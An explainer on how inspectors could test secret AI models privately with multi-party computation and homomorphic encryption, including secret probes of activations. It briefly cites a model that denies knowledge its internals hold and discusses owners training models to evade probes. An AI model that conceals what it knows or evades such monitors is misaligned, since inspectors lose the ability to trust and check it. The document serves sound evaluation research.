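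Suppose the machines need to test whether x is below 10. This is true exactly when the masked value is between 60 and 69. The dealer has the mask, so it can prepare keys for a function that equals 1 from 60 to 69 and 0 everywhere else. Given a masked value of 65, the inspector's key might produce 37 and the owner's key 65. These are shares of 1, since they add up to 102. Neither machine can determine the answer or where the interval lies.

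The simplest keys would be long tables. The inspector would get 101 random numbers, and the owner would get 101 numbers that combine with them to give the right answers. But most models Gupta and colleagues tested need values of around 50 bits, so a table would have about a quadrillion entries.

Practical systems use a compressed key. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a binary tree. Each machine starts from a short random seed and expands it into two seeds, then four, and so on, until there is one for every possible input. Corrections included in the keys make the two machines' seeds identical everywhere except along one secret path. Identical seeds produce outputs that cancel, and the outputs at the end of the secret path add up to a chosen value. The key's length grows with the number of bits in the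 input, so 50-bit values are manageable. A machine also expands only the branches it needs. Comparison keys use the same kind of tree.

Ma and colleagues found that most of the awkward operations on single numbers need at most two uses of such keys. One returns shares of the answers to several comparisons at once. The other, an interval lookup, divides the possible inputs into intervals, each with its own simple formula, and returns shares of the coefficients for the interval containing x. The machines then evaluate the formula with Beaver triples, while the choice of formula stays hidden from them.

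They also had to keep the size of the keys from leaking the mask. If r is 95, the values of x below 10 correspond to two intervals of masked values, from 95 to 100 and from 0 to 3. A longer key would reveal the split, so they pad all keys for the same operation to the same length.

A good approximation can make the tables much smaller. GeLU is nearly the same as ReLU, a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At the precision Gupta and colleagues use, the two functions differ only between −4 and 4, and the difference is symmetric around zero. They therefore compute ReLU with a comparison and look up the difference in a table of 256 entries. For exponentials, they replace a table of 65,536 entries with two of 256, using the fact that e⁻⁽ᵘ⁺ᵛ⁾ equals e⁻ᵘ times e⁻ᵛ.

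Because of these approximations, the inspector tests a slightly altered copy of the model. The effect on scores seems small. When Ma and colleagues compared their arithmetic with ordinary inference on several BERT and GPT models, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

A bigger drawback is that the machines can use each mask and key only once, for the same reason that they cannot reuse *a* in a triple. Every number that goes through one of these operations therefore needs fresh keys. For a single query to Llama-2-7B, the keys total 256 gigabytes, according to a figure Xue and colleagues cite.

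### Encrypting the linear layers

Another family of systems uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for everything else. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* describes this combination as typical for two parties. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, give a recent example. With the inspector as the client and the owner as the server, a layer would go as follows:

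1. The inspector encrypts the activations with a key that only it can undo, and the owner multiplies them by its weights. The owner can read its own weights, so it never has to send them anywhere, even as shares.
2. The owner adds a random mask to the encrypted result and returns it. The inspector decrypts the masked numbers. Its masked numbers and the owner's mask now form a pair of shares.
3. The two machines use MPC on these shares for softmax, GeLU or normalisation.
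4. The inspector encrypts its share of the outcome, and the owner adds its own share under the encryption. The next matrix product can then begin.

The matrix products no longer need triples, so they don't need a dealer either. But the owner's machine has to do slow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and every switch between the two methods adds communication. Zhu and colleagues halve the data sent in each switch by packing two real numbers into each complex number they encrypt.

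### What a security proof promises

Yao required that each party learn only what follows from its own input and the result. Cryptographers now define this requirement precisely using simulation. A party's view consists of its input, its random numbers and every message it receives. A protocol is secure if an efficient program, called a simulator, can take only that party's input and output and produce a view that nobody can feasibly distinguish from the real one. If an inspector could generate such a view from its own prompts and the final score, it learns nothing about the weights from the exchange beyond what those prompts and that score reveal.

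In the multiplication above, the owner sends the inspector 95 and 42. A simulator can replace these with two random numbers from 0 to 100, and the inspector could not tell the difference, because the owner's shares of a and b make the real messages just as random.

Designers usually prove each operation secure and then show that the operations stay secure when combined. Zhu and colleagues replace the real messages with simulated ones, one part of the model at a time, until the whole run is simulated. Neither party could notice the change at any step.

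This guarantee is strong but conditional. Most proofs assume that the parties are semi-honest, that the pseudorandom generators and encryption schemes are sound, and that any dealer keeps its random numbers secret.

The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that the protocol treats as public. In most systems these include the length of the prompt, and Das and colleagues found that researchers handle such leaks inconsistently. An inspector can hide the lengths by padding all 1,000 prompts to match the longest, but processing the padding takes extra computation.

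### Who supplies the randomness

The inspector and the owner can make triples by themselves. Each picks random shares of a and b. To get shares of the product, they need to multiply each side's share of a by the other side's share of b. The inspector can encrypt its shares homomorphically and send them to the owner, who computes the sum of these two products under the encryption, subtracts a random number and sends back the result. The inspector decrypts the result and keeps it as its share of the sum, and the owner keeps the random number as its share.

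They could also use oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of several messages and learns nothing about the others, while the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver got. Both methods involve a lot of extra work. Function secret sharing is even worse without a dealer because, as Xue and colleagues explain, the two parties need a round of communication for every level of the tree to make the keys.

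A dealer makes this much more efficient. It can do all its work before the test begins and never receives a prompt or a weight, so it requires far less trust than a third party that runs the test itself.

A dealer that colludes with one party can still expose the other's secrets. Suppose it tells the owner that a was 20. The owner has already seen d = 86, and 86 + 20 is 5 modulo 101, which is the inspector's probe. If the dealer instead tells the inspector that b was 30, the inspector can recover the weight in the same way. The parties can look for faulty triples by revealing a random sample and checking that c = ab, but this check cannot show whether the dealer kept a copy of the triples.

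Gupta and colleagues assume a trusted dealer in Sigma, although they note that two-party protocols could replace the dealer. Rajore and colleagues say their MPC system requires no trust in any entity, but they measured it with Sigma, so their figure of 12 seconds per test item also depends on a trusted dealer.

With three parties, the machines can avoid triples. They split each number into three shares and each machine holds two, so any two machines can reconstruct the number but one alone cannot. Multiplying two secrets produces nine products of shares, and each machine can compute three of them from the shares it holds. The MPC system PUMA uses three parties, as did Buchsbaum and colleagues' loan prototype.

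This arrangement requires an honest majority, so no two of the three parties may collude. In an inspection, the inspector and the owner would be two of the parties, and both would depend on the third. If the third party colluded with the owner, it would expose the prompts, and if it colluded with the inspector, it would expose the weights. It would also have to take part throughout the test, whereas a dealer can leave before the test starts.

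It is hard to see who could play either role between rival states. A neutral country or an international body could be the dealer, and would see much less than if it ran the test itself. But a single undetected leak from the dealer could reveal a frontier model's weights, and each state would have to consider how much the other might pay for such a leak.

Xue and colleagues propose using hardware as the dealer, with a protected module in each server that generates the keys. But in the main version of their design, the modules also see the secret inputs. The researchers acknowledge that function secret sharing then adds no formal confidentiality over having the module compute the operation directly. States that trusted such a module could use an enclave instead.

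Two states might also build a dealer machine together, run it in a sealed room, carry away their shares on disks, and destroy the machine before the test. At 256 gigabytes per query, 1,000 queries to Llama-2-7B would require 256 terabytes, which is feasible. Both states would still need to be certain that nobody had tampered with the machine or copied the disks. Rival states would probably do better without a dealer, accepting slower preprocessing.

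### What changes if a party cheats

A security proof that assumes semi-honest parties does not cover a party that sends false numbers. If the owner adds 1 to its final share in the earlier example, the result becomes 36 and the inspector cannot detect the change.

Protocols with malicious security attach a tag to each secret value. The tag is the value times a secret key, and the machines hold both the tag and the key as shares. An owner that changes a value by 1 would have to change its tag by exactly the key, which it doesn't know. Modulo 101, a guess would be right about 1% of the time, so real systems use much larger numbers. If a check fails, the honest party stops.

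Malicious security prevents a party from falsifying the computation undetected, but not from entering the wrong weights at the start. In many such protocols, a party can also see the score and quit before the other side receives it. Xue and colleagues estimate from a performance model that malicious security makes their system 2.5 to 3.5 times slower on a local network. Only four of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' survey assume malicious parties.

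### Keeping the architecture secret

TRUCE's MPC option reveals the model's architecture to the inspector, which is not unusual. Zhu and colleagues state that both parties know the architecture, and Gupta and colleagues define the task as computing a public function of two secret inputs. When researchers in this field say that a system protects the model, they usually mean that it hides only the weights.

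Private function evaluation also hides the function, by making its description another secret input. The general method uses a universal circuit, which can imitate any circuit up to a given size. The owner enters a description of its model, the inspector enters a prompt, and the machines run the universal circuit under ordinary MPC. The inspector learns only an upper limit on the model's size.

Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 that a universal circuit for n gates needs a number of gates proportional to n log n. Llama-2-7B performs about seven billion multiplications per token, and each takes a few thousand gates, so its circuit has over ten trillion gates. With known constructions, the universal version would be more than 100 times larger. The machines would also no longer be able to use the efficient matrix triples, because a universal circuit works on individual gates.

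An owner could hide a few details with much less computation. In most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector, so a layer whose output weights are all zero changes nothing. An owner could add 20 such layers to a 60-layer model and run it as an 80-layer model. The inspector would learn only that the model had at most 80 layers, and the run would take about a third more computation. This would not hide an unusual design, which may be what the owner most wants to protect.

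### Systems that protect only the prompts

Das and colleagues count 49 of their 62 systems as protecting both the inputs and the weights. The others protect less, so a fast result from one of them may be of little use for inspection. FuseFSS, for example, treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. It was designed for clients who want to hide their prompts from the companies that host a model, and as published it does not provide mutual privacy. An inspection system could still adopt its methods for softmax and activation functions, which also work alongside linear layers with secret weights. But timings for a model with public weights may be too optimistic, because when both machines know the weights, each can multiply its own shares by them without communicating. Secret weights require triples or homomorphic encryption.

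FuseFSS also assumes two servers that do not collude, with the client's prompt split between them. If outside companies ran both servers, the inspector would have to trust them not to combine their shares. In an inspection, the inspector can run one server and the owner the other. Neither has a reason to collude, because doing so would give away its own secret.

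## How homomorphic encryption runs a model on encrypted probes

Under MPC, the inspector's and the owner's machines exchange messages at every layer of the model. With homomorphic encryption, the inspector can send an encrypted prompt, disconnect, and collect an encrypted answer later. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, describe the usual arrangement. Their system, Themis, runs Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. With the inspector as the client and the owner as the server, one test item goes as follows:

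1. The inspector cuts its prompt into tokens, looks up the vector for each token, and encrypts the vectors with a key that it keeps.
2. It sends the owner the ciphertexts and some evaluation keys, which allow computation on the ciphertexts but not decryption.
3. The owner runs all the layers. Its weights stay in plaintext on its own machine, while everything that depends on the prompt stays encrypted.
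4. The owner returns an encrypted result, and the inspector decrypts it.

The first step reveals part of the model, because the table of token vectors is part of the weights. In Llama-3-8B, the table holds about half a billion of the eight billion weights. Anyone can download this model, so its table was not secret. The owner of a secret model could keep the table private and do the lookup under encryption, but this would add another large matrix product.

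A multiple-choice question needs only one pass through the model. For a longer answer, the inspector can decrypt each new token and send it back encrypted for the next pass. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents a system that instead runs the whole generation loop under encryption on the server.

### Encrypting a single number

Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. A version with single numbers shows how it works, though it is far too small to be secure.

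Let all arithmetic be modulo 1,000,000, which means keeping only the last six digits. The inspector's key is s = 321 and its probe is 5, which it writes as 5,000 to leave room for three decimal places. It picks a random number a = 314,159 and a small random error e = 3, and computes

b = 5,000 + e − a × s = 159,964.

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The inspector decrypts the pair by computing b + a × s = 5,003, which it reads as 5.003. To anyone without the key, b looks random.

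The error protects the key. Without it, someone who knew one probe and its ciphertext could solve the equation for the key s. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the key when there are thousands of unknowns and every equation contains a small error. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors.

CKKS leaves a small error in the result. OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 3* gives the example of adding encryptions of 2 and 3, which might decrypt to 4.99 or 5.01. This error is usually acceptable for a language model, whose arithmetic is already approximate.

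To multiply the probe by a weight of 7, the owner multiplies both numbers in the pair by 7 and gets (199,113, 119,748). The inspector decrypts this to 35,021, which represents 35.021. To add two ciphertexts, the owner adds their first numbers together and their second numbers together. These two operations are enough to compute a weighted sum, which is most of what a layer computes.

### Packing and rotating

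In the real scheme, a, b and s are polynomials. In Themis, they have 65,536 coefficients, and one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers in separate slots. Each addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. Llama-3-8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so a ciphertext can hold eight tokens and a 128-token prompt fills 16 ciphertexts.

A matrix product also has to combine numbers from different slots. The owner does this by rotating the ciphertext, which shifts every number by the same number of places. For example, if the slots hold (5, 6) and the weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the product is (17, 39).

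1. The owner multiplies the slots by the matrix's main diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24).
2. It rotates the original ciphertext by one place to get (6, 5), and multiplies by the other diagonal, (2, 3), to get (12, 15).
3. It adds the two results and gets (17, 39).

For a matrix A with D rows and columns, the general formula is

Ax = D₀ ⊙ x + D₁ ⊙ rot₁(x) + … + D_(D−1) ⊙ rot_(D−1)(x),

where D_k is the k-th diagonal, rot_k rotates by k places, and ⊙ multiplies slot by slot.

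Rotations take a lot of computation. Rotating a ciphertext also rotates the key it depends on, so the owner has to use an evaluation key to convert the result back to the original key. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that every rotation and every product of two ciphertexts needs this conversion, called a key switch.

Much of the progress in this field therefore comes from arranging the numbers better. During generation, for example, the model processes one token at a time, and the token's 4,096 numbers would fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the spare slots with copies of those numbers, interleaved so that different copies can be multiplied by different parts of the matrix. This takes about a seventh as many rotations as an adapted version of an earlier method.

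Even plaintext weights take work to prepare, because the owner has to pack them into polynomials that match the ciphertexts' layout. When Fan and colleagues first adapted an older layout to Llama-3-8B, each layer needed 425,984 of these polynomials, and preparing them took nearly two-thirds of the time spent on matrix products. Themis uses a layout that lets the owner reuse each polynomial for several ciphertexts.

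### When the multiplications run out

The owner also multiplies the weight by 1,000, so 0.7 becomes 700. Multiplying 5,003 by 700 gives 3,502,100, which represents 3.502100 and no longer fits below a million. CKKS therefore starts with a much larger modulus. After each multiplication, the owner divides the ciphertext and the modulus by the scale, here 1,000. A modulus of 10¹⁸ shrinks to 10¹⁵ after one multiplication and 10¹² after two.

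Each such step uses one level, and a ciphertext with no levels left cannot be multiplied again. Themis starts with 37 levels of about 59 bits each. The number of levels a computation needs depends on its multiplicative depth, the length of its longest chain of multiplications in which each depends on the one before. Multiplications done in parallel use only one level in total.

Two ciphertexts are harder to multiply than a ciphertext and a known number. If the pairs are (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the product of their contents is

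(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a result with three parts instead of two, and decrypting it requires s², the square of the secret key. Relinearisation turns the result back into a pair, using an evaluation key that contains s² in encrypted form. According to *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022), relinearisation takes about as much computation as the multiplication, while multiplying by a known number takes almost none in comparison. The errors also grow more, because the multiplication scales each ciphertext's error by the other's message.

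The owner can't entirely avoid multiplying encrypted values by one another. In attention, the model multiplies vectors from different tokens together, and all of these vectors depend on the secret prompt.

When the levels run out, the owner has to bootstrap the ciphertext, which restores a large modulus. Just switching to a larger modulus doesn't work, because it would leave unwanted multiples of the old modulus in the result. In the small example, b + a × s is really 101,005,003, and reducing it modulo a million removes the extra 101 million. Bootstrapping removes this excess under encryption, using a polynomial that approximates taking the remainder. This takes many multiplications, uses up some of the restored levels, and adds a small error.

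A language model needs a lot of bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* reports 11,751 bootstraps for generating one token with GPT-2 small, an old model with about 124 million weights. Better packing, reusing work on earlier tokens and other optimisations reduced this to 1,072.

### Who should hold the key

The owner and the inspector could also swap roles. The owner would encrypt the model's weights and send them to the inspector, who would run the encrypted model on prompts that never leave the inspector's machine. But the first layer's output would already be a ciphertext, so every later matrix product would multiply two ciphertexts. The encrypted weights would also take up far more space. At Themis's settings, a full-size ciphertext takes up roughly 40 megabytes, so eight billion weights would need around ten terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes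 unencrypted.

The owner would then have to decrypt the result. An answer can reveal a lot about the question, so the inspector would need to grade the answers while they are still encrypted and return only the score. A dishonest owner could misreport that score, and a dishonest inspector could get the owner to decrypt a few of the model's weights by returning those encrypted weights instead of the score.

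*FHE for Open Model Audits* suggests a joint key instead. Each side uses its part of the key to partially decrypt the result, then sends that partial decryption to the other. Combining the two partial decryptions gives the score. The owner can still compute with plaintext weights, so not every multiplication has to be between two ciphertexts. If someone else does the computing, the weights must be encrypted too.

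| Arrangement | Who computes | Matrix products with weights | Who can decrypt | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector encrypts prompts | Owner | Ciphertext by known number | Inspector | Returned ciphertext may reveal weights |
| Owner encrypts weights | Inspector | Ciphertext by ciphertext after the first layer | Owner | Inspector can get weights decrypted; owner can misreport the score |
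| Joint key, weights in plaintext | Owner | Ciphertext by known number | Both together | Partial decryptions may reveal secrets |
| Joint key, weights encrypted | Inspector or a third party | Ciphertext by ciphertext after the first layer | Both together | Partial decryptions may reveal secrets |

The first arrangement is the most practical for a large model, mainly because it keeps the weights in plaintext and needs no joint decryption.

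### Turning softmax into polynomials

CKKS can only add and multiply, so it can only compute polynomials. Llama-3-8B also needs softmax, normalisation and an activation function called SiLU, which is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The owner has to replace each of these with a polynomial that approximates it closely enough over the range of inputs the owner expects.

Let E_d be the smallest possible worst-case error when a polynomial of degree at most d approximates a function over an interval, and let h be half the interval's length. Fan and colleagues cite a standard bound:

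E_d ≤ C × (h / d)ʳ.

Here r measures how smooth the function is, and C is a constant that depends on the function. To keep the error below a tolerance τ, it is therefore enough to choose

d ≥ h × (C / τ)^(1/r).

For a fixed C, doubling the range of inputs doubles the degree given by the bound. If r is 2, making the error 100 times smaller multiplies that degree by 10. The bound gives a sufficient degree, and very smooth functions such as the exponential need a much lower one, but a wider range still makes them harder to approximate. A higher degree takes more multiplications and more levels. A polynomial of degree 64 needs at least six multiplications in a row.

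The owner can save work by accepting larger errors where they do little harm. Fan and colleagues began with a tolerance of 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, for every function. They then added random errors to an ordinary copy of the model to see how much error it could withstand. This let them raise the tolerance for SiLU to about 0.02, which cut the average degree from 64 to 23. The reduction was useful because SiLU acts on 14,336 numbers per token.

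Softmax takes more steps. Fan and colleagues use a method by Cho and colleagues, which relies on the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

Suppose two scores are 0 and −2. The owner halves them to 0 and −1, whose softmax is about 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring these and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.88 and 0.12, the softmax of the original scores. The owner can shrink the scores further and repeat the squaring, so the exponential only has to cover a narrow range. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two rounds of squaring, and the last layer needs five.

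Themis subtracts a fixed number instead of finding the largest score, because comparisons are awkward to express as polynomials. The owner chose this number in advance from sample texts.

In Fan and colleagues' first version, matrix products took about three-quarters of a layer's running time and the non-linear functions took 9%. This differs from Das and colleagues' observation that cryptography makes the small non-linear steps the slow part.

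The substitution seems to do little harm to the model. Fan and colleagues found that it raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 12.67 to 12.79. This evidence is limited because they used only eight short passages and ran the polynomials on unencrypted data. They do not report the encrypted model's perplexity, but in a separate test that model predicted the expected next token in all three runs.

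Unusual prompts are a bigger concern for an inspector, because a high-degree polynomial soon produces enormous values outside its intended range. Fan and colleagues set the ranges using ordinary text and widened them by a factor of 1.2, but they acknowledge that some inputs may still not fit. A prompt designed to break a model's safeguards might well push activations outside the usual range, and a strange answer could then be caused by the polynomials rather than the model. The owner couldn't see that this had happened, because the activations are encrypted. The inspector could first ask the owner to run the same polynomials on unusual public prompts to see how often the polynomials fail.

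Changing the model would avoid some of these approximations. *Power-Softmax* (2024) proposes an attention function based on powers, which is easier to express as a polynomial, and reports performance comparable to ordinary models on several benchmarks. But an inspector wants to test the model the owner actually uses, not a version with a different attention function.

### Attention sinks and outliers

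A few extreme activations can slow the whole computation. All the slots in a ciphertext go through the same polynomial, so if one value is 1,000 and thousands of others are below 10, the owner still needs a polynomial that covers values up to 1,000.

Language models produce such values in two main ways. Special tokens at the start of a text often act as attention sinks, which means they attract a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. Their activations can be far larger than those of later tokens. A few of the 4,096 positions in the vectors also hold large values across many layers and tokens.

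Park and colleagues, whose methods Fan and colleagues adopt, handled attention sinks by putting a fixed prefix before every prompt. The prefix contains nothing secret, so the owner can compute its activations in advance without encryption. The extreme values then occur in the prefix, and the values for the encrypted tokens stay within a narrower range.

For the other outliers, they used QuaRot, which mixes the entries of a vector. For example, it can turn (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50). The vector keeps its length, but its largest entry is half as big. The owner adjusts the neighbouring weights to undo the mixing, so the model computes the same function. The owner can do most of this before the test, and that part adds no work under encryption.

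### Hiding the prompt does not hide the weights

The weights can leak even though, in the usual arrangement, they never leave the owner's machine. In the small example, the inspector sent (314,159, 159,964) and received (199,113, 119,748). It can divide the first number it received by the first number it sent, modulo a million, and find that the weight is 7.

The owner could disguise the pair by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which changes both numbers but barely affects the result. The error would still reveal the weight, because the inspector chose an error of 3 and would get back one close to 21.

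Kluczniak and Santato, in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), stress that the ordinary security of homomorphic encryption protects only the encrypted message. Hiding the computation also requires circuit privacy, which means the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result. They give the first formal study of circuit privacy for CKKS. In their method, the owner adds an encryption of zero and a large amount of random noise (known as noise flooding).

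For 128-bit security, a common standard, the noise must be more than 2⁶⁴ times as large as the error it hides. Kluczniak and Santato calculate that a simple computation needs about 86 bits of noise and a network with three layers of width 256 about 128 bits. They also prove that much less noise would allow an efficient attack. The owner would have to leave a few levels unused at the end to keep the answer readable above the noise. This happens only once per answer, so it probably wouldn't slow the test much, but a language model with hundreds of bootstraps would need its own analysis.

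Recovering weights from a full forward pass would be far harder than dividing by 7, because the pass mixes together the errors from a huge number of operations. Without circuit privacy, though, the owner has no proof that it is impossible.

Fan and colleagues say that Themis does not protect the model's weights, which they treat as public. Yu and colleagues claim that their system keeps the weights confidential from a semi-honest client, and that its security reduces to that of CKKS. That reduction supports the privacy of the prompts, but CKKS's ordinary security doesn't cover the weights. An inspection system based on either design would also need circuit privacy.

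With circuit privacy, homomorphic encryption could hide more about the model than MPC usually does. The inspector's machine takes no part in the computation, so the inspector doesn't need to know the model's architecture. The inspector could still learn something about it from the running time, the evaluation keys the owner asks for, and the limit on multiplicative depth.

A joint key doesn't remove the need for noise. Kluczniak and Santato show that the partial decryptions need about as much noise flooding, although some cryptographers have assumed that encrypting the computation too would provide protection. Two parties need about 81 bits of noise to jointly decrypt one result, and about 86 bits to decrypt roughly 1,000.

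### Reporting a result without exposing the key

The inspector also has to be careful about what it reports. Suppose it tells the owner that the decrypted result was 35.021. The owner still has the ciphertext (199,113, 119,748), so it knows that

119,748 + 199,113 × s = 35,021 (modulo 1,000,000).

The only solution is s = 321, so the owner now has the key and can decrypt every prompt encrypted with it. If the inspector had said 35, the unknown error would still have protected the key.

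Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that this attack works on real CKKS software. The attacker needs only the inputs to some computation, the ciphertexts and the decrypted results, and doesn't tamper with anything. Li and Micciancio computed averages, variances and other simple functions using the main open-source libraries, with 100 runs for each setting. In most settings they recovered the key every time, and each run took at most about a minute.

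The software had no bug and the designers' security proof was correct, but the proof used the usual definition of security, which did not cover approximate results. That definition assumes that an attacker who knows the inputs and the function can work out the result, and so learns nothing new from seeing it decrypted. This is true of exact encryption, but a decrypted CKKS result also contains the error.

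The attack has little effect on someone who keeps the decrypted results private. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the developers of the widely used OpenFHE library, says the problem arises when people publish results or share them with someone they don't fully trust. An inspection is such a case, because the inspector normally has to report something to the owner.

A score of 0.730 is safe from this attack. If the inspector decrypts the answers and marks them itself, the score is a count of right answers and contains no encryption error. If the owner's machine marks them under encryption, the inspector might decrypt 0.7300214, but it can round this to 0.730 because the true score is a multiple of 0.001. Publishing long lists of unrounded token probabilities or activations so that the owner can check the marking would be much riskier.

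The danger is greater if the owner encrypts the weights and the inspector runs the computation. The key then protects the whole model, the inspector holds all the ciphertexts, and the owner has to give the inspector decrypted results. One careless disclosure could expose the weights. With a joint key, both parties see the decrypted result, so rounding it afterwards is too late.

Library developers responded quickly after Li and Micciancio warned them in October 2020. Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020), in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, discussed which applications were at risk and extended their own library. Several libraries now add noise during decryption, but OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* warn that the library's default protection is not provably secure under Li and Micciancio's stricter definition, and describe a separate noise-flooding mode for meeting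 it. The extra noise in that mode is around 30 bits above the existing error, according to an answer on OpenFHE's forum, *In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?* The default is meant as a safeguard against accidental sharing, so an inspector who plans to share unrounded results should not rely on it.

Rounding and flooding also depend on the owner returning honestly computed ciphertexts. Li and Micciancio note that no homomorphic scheme can withstand an attacker who freely chooses ciphertexts and sees them decrypted. A malicious owner could return a ciphertext built so that the answer, and therefore the score, depends on part of the key. A single score reveals little, so the inspector can limit the leak by using a new key for every test.

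## Hiding probes of the model's internals

An inspector may want to examine a model's activations because its answers can be misleading. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refuses to admit it knows the user's gender when asked directly, although its internals contain that information.

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. It consists of a threshold t and a direction p, a list of numbers as long as the activation h. The inspector multiplies p and h entry by entry, adds the products to get p·h, and checks whether p·h > t. If p = (2, −1), h = (3, 5) and t = 0, then p·h = 6 − 5 = 1 and the probe gives a positive result. In Llama-3-8B, both lists have 4,096 entries.

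Researchers find the direction from labelled examples. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) uses examples of appropriate and inappropriate sharing of personal information, records h at the last token, and fits the formula

P(appropriate) = σ(w · (h − μ)/s + b).

Here μ and s are the average and spread of each entry, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure chooses w and b. The probability exceeds one half exactly when p·h > t, where p = w/s and t = p·μ − b.

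Nobody seems to have published a system that runs a secret probe on a secret language model. The resource requirements in the next two cases are calculated from the size of Llama-3-8B, not measured.

### If the owner may see the prompt

The prompt may be harmless but the direction secret, perhaps because the inspector doesn't want the owner to train the model to evade it. In that case, the owner can compute h in the ordinary way, and only the inner product needs encryption. The inner product takes 4,096 multiplications, about two million times fewer than the roughly 8 billion in a full pass on one token.

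With homomorphic encryption, the test could go as follows:

1. The inspector sends the prompt openly and the direction p encrypted.
2. The owner runs the prompt up to the chosen layer and gets h.
3. The owner multiplies the encrypted p by h, slot by slot, and adds up the 4,096 products using 12 rotations.
4. The owner masks the result and returns it, which leaves the two sides with shares of p·h.
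5. The two machines compare p·h with t under MPC and reveal only whether it is larger.

None of this needs bootstrapping, but the owner would still have to add flooding noise in step 4, because the returned ciphertext could otherwise reveal h. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023) uses a similar building block for whole matrices. The final comparison takes only 3,456 bits (432 bytes) of communication with the method in *SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

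Cryptographers have also designed schemes specifically for inner products. *Function-Hiding Inner Product Encryption*, by Bishop, Jain and Kowalczyk, turns one vector into a ciphertext and the other into a key, and anyone who holds both learns the inner product. To use this scheme for a secret probe, a third party would have to hold the master key that makes both the ciphertexts and the keys. An inspector with the master key could make keys for as many directions as it liked and read the whole activation.

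The main weakness of this low-compute arrangement is that the owner knows the prompt and can supply a false h. The owner doesn't know the direction, so it can't aim for a particular score, but it could substitute the activation from a question about cooking, which would probably pass most tests for dangerous knowledge. The inspector would need a proof that h came from the committed weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes committing to all the weights and activations and checking random paths through the network. But an inspector who checked them directly would see the weights along those paths.

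The inspector also needs activations from the owner's model to find a direction, because a direction that works on one model generally doesn't work on another. If the owner sees the labelled examples, it can train the same probe itself.

One solution would be to send the texts openly and encrypt only the labels: +1 for examples of the concept, −1 for counterexamples and 0 for decoys. The owner multiplies each activation by its encrypted label and adds up the results. With equal numbers of examples and counterexamples, the sum is proportional to the difference between their average activations, a direction that often makes a reasonable probe. For 200 texts this takes 819,200 multiplications, about a ten-thousandth of the number in a full pass on one token. The two sides could keep the direction as shares, so that neither sees it. The decoys would have to disguise the concept, though, since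 an owner who receives 50 texts about lying can guess what the probe is for.

### If the prompt is secret too

If the prompt is secret, the owner cannot compute h openly, so every layer up to the probed one has to run under encryption. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of about 218 million weights each, so a probe after layer 16 needs about 3.5 billion encrypted multiplications for every token of the prompt. The inner product needs only 4,096 more, so hiding the direction as well adds almost no computation when the prompt is already secret.

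A probe can take less work than generating an answer, because the run stops at layer 16 and produces no text. For a 100-token prompt, producing a 200-token answer would take more than six times as many multiplications as the probe. A multiple-choice question needs only one pass through the model, so the probe saves at most about half the work.

MPC suits this case well. The machines already hold h as shares, so the inspector only has to enter p as shares for the machines to multiply the two with Beaver triples. In the usual homomorphic arrangement, h is encrypted with the inspector's key, so returning it would reveal the whole activation to the inspector. The owner would first have to multiply it by an encrypted p and return only a masked inner product. MPC with malicious security would also prevent the owner from substituting a false h, but not from supplying false weights.

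Adding a secret steering vector to h reverses the pattern. If the prompt is public, the layers before the vector is added can run unencrypted, but all later layers must run under encryption because they depend on the vector. Steering at layer 16 would therefore take about as much encrypted computation on the prompt as a secret-prompt probe at that layer. To see the effect, the inspector would then have to generate an answer under encryption as well.

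### What repeated readings give away

Exact values of p·h reveal much more than a yes or no. In the small example, the direction (2, −1) gives a reading of 1, and a second direction, (1, 1), gives 8. Only the activation (3, 5) fits both readings, so the inspector knows h completely.

The same algebra works for Llama-3-8B with 4,096 independent directions. *Inner-Product Functional Encryption with Fine-Grained Access Control* warns of this problem in schemes like Bishop and colleagues', where n keys are generally enough to recover a message of length n. The owner can't see a probe's direction, so it can't spot an abusive one such as (1, 0, 0, …), which reads out the first entry.

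Activations can in turn reveal weights. An inspector can solve for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns by reading 4,096 independent inputs and the corresponding outputs. This would take about 34 million exact readings. A test with 1,000 prompts and one reading each yields only 1,000, but an owner who allowed unlimited exact readings would eventually reveal the model.

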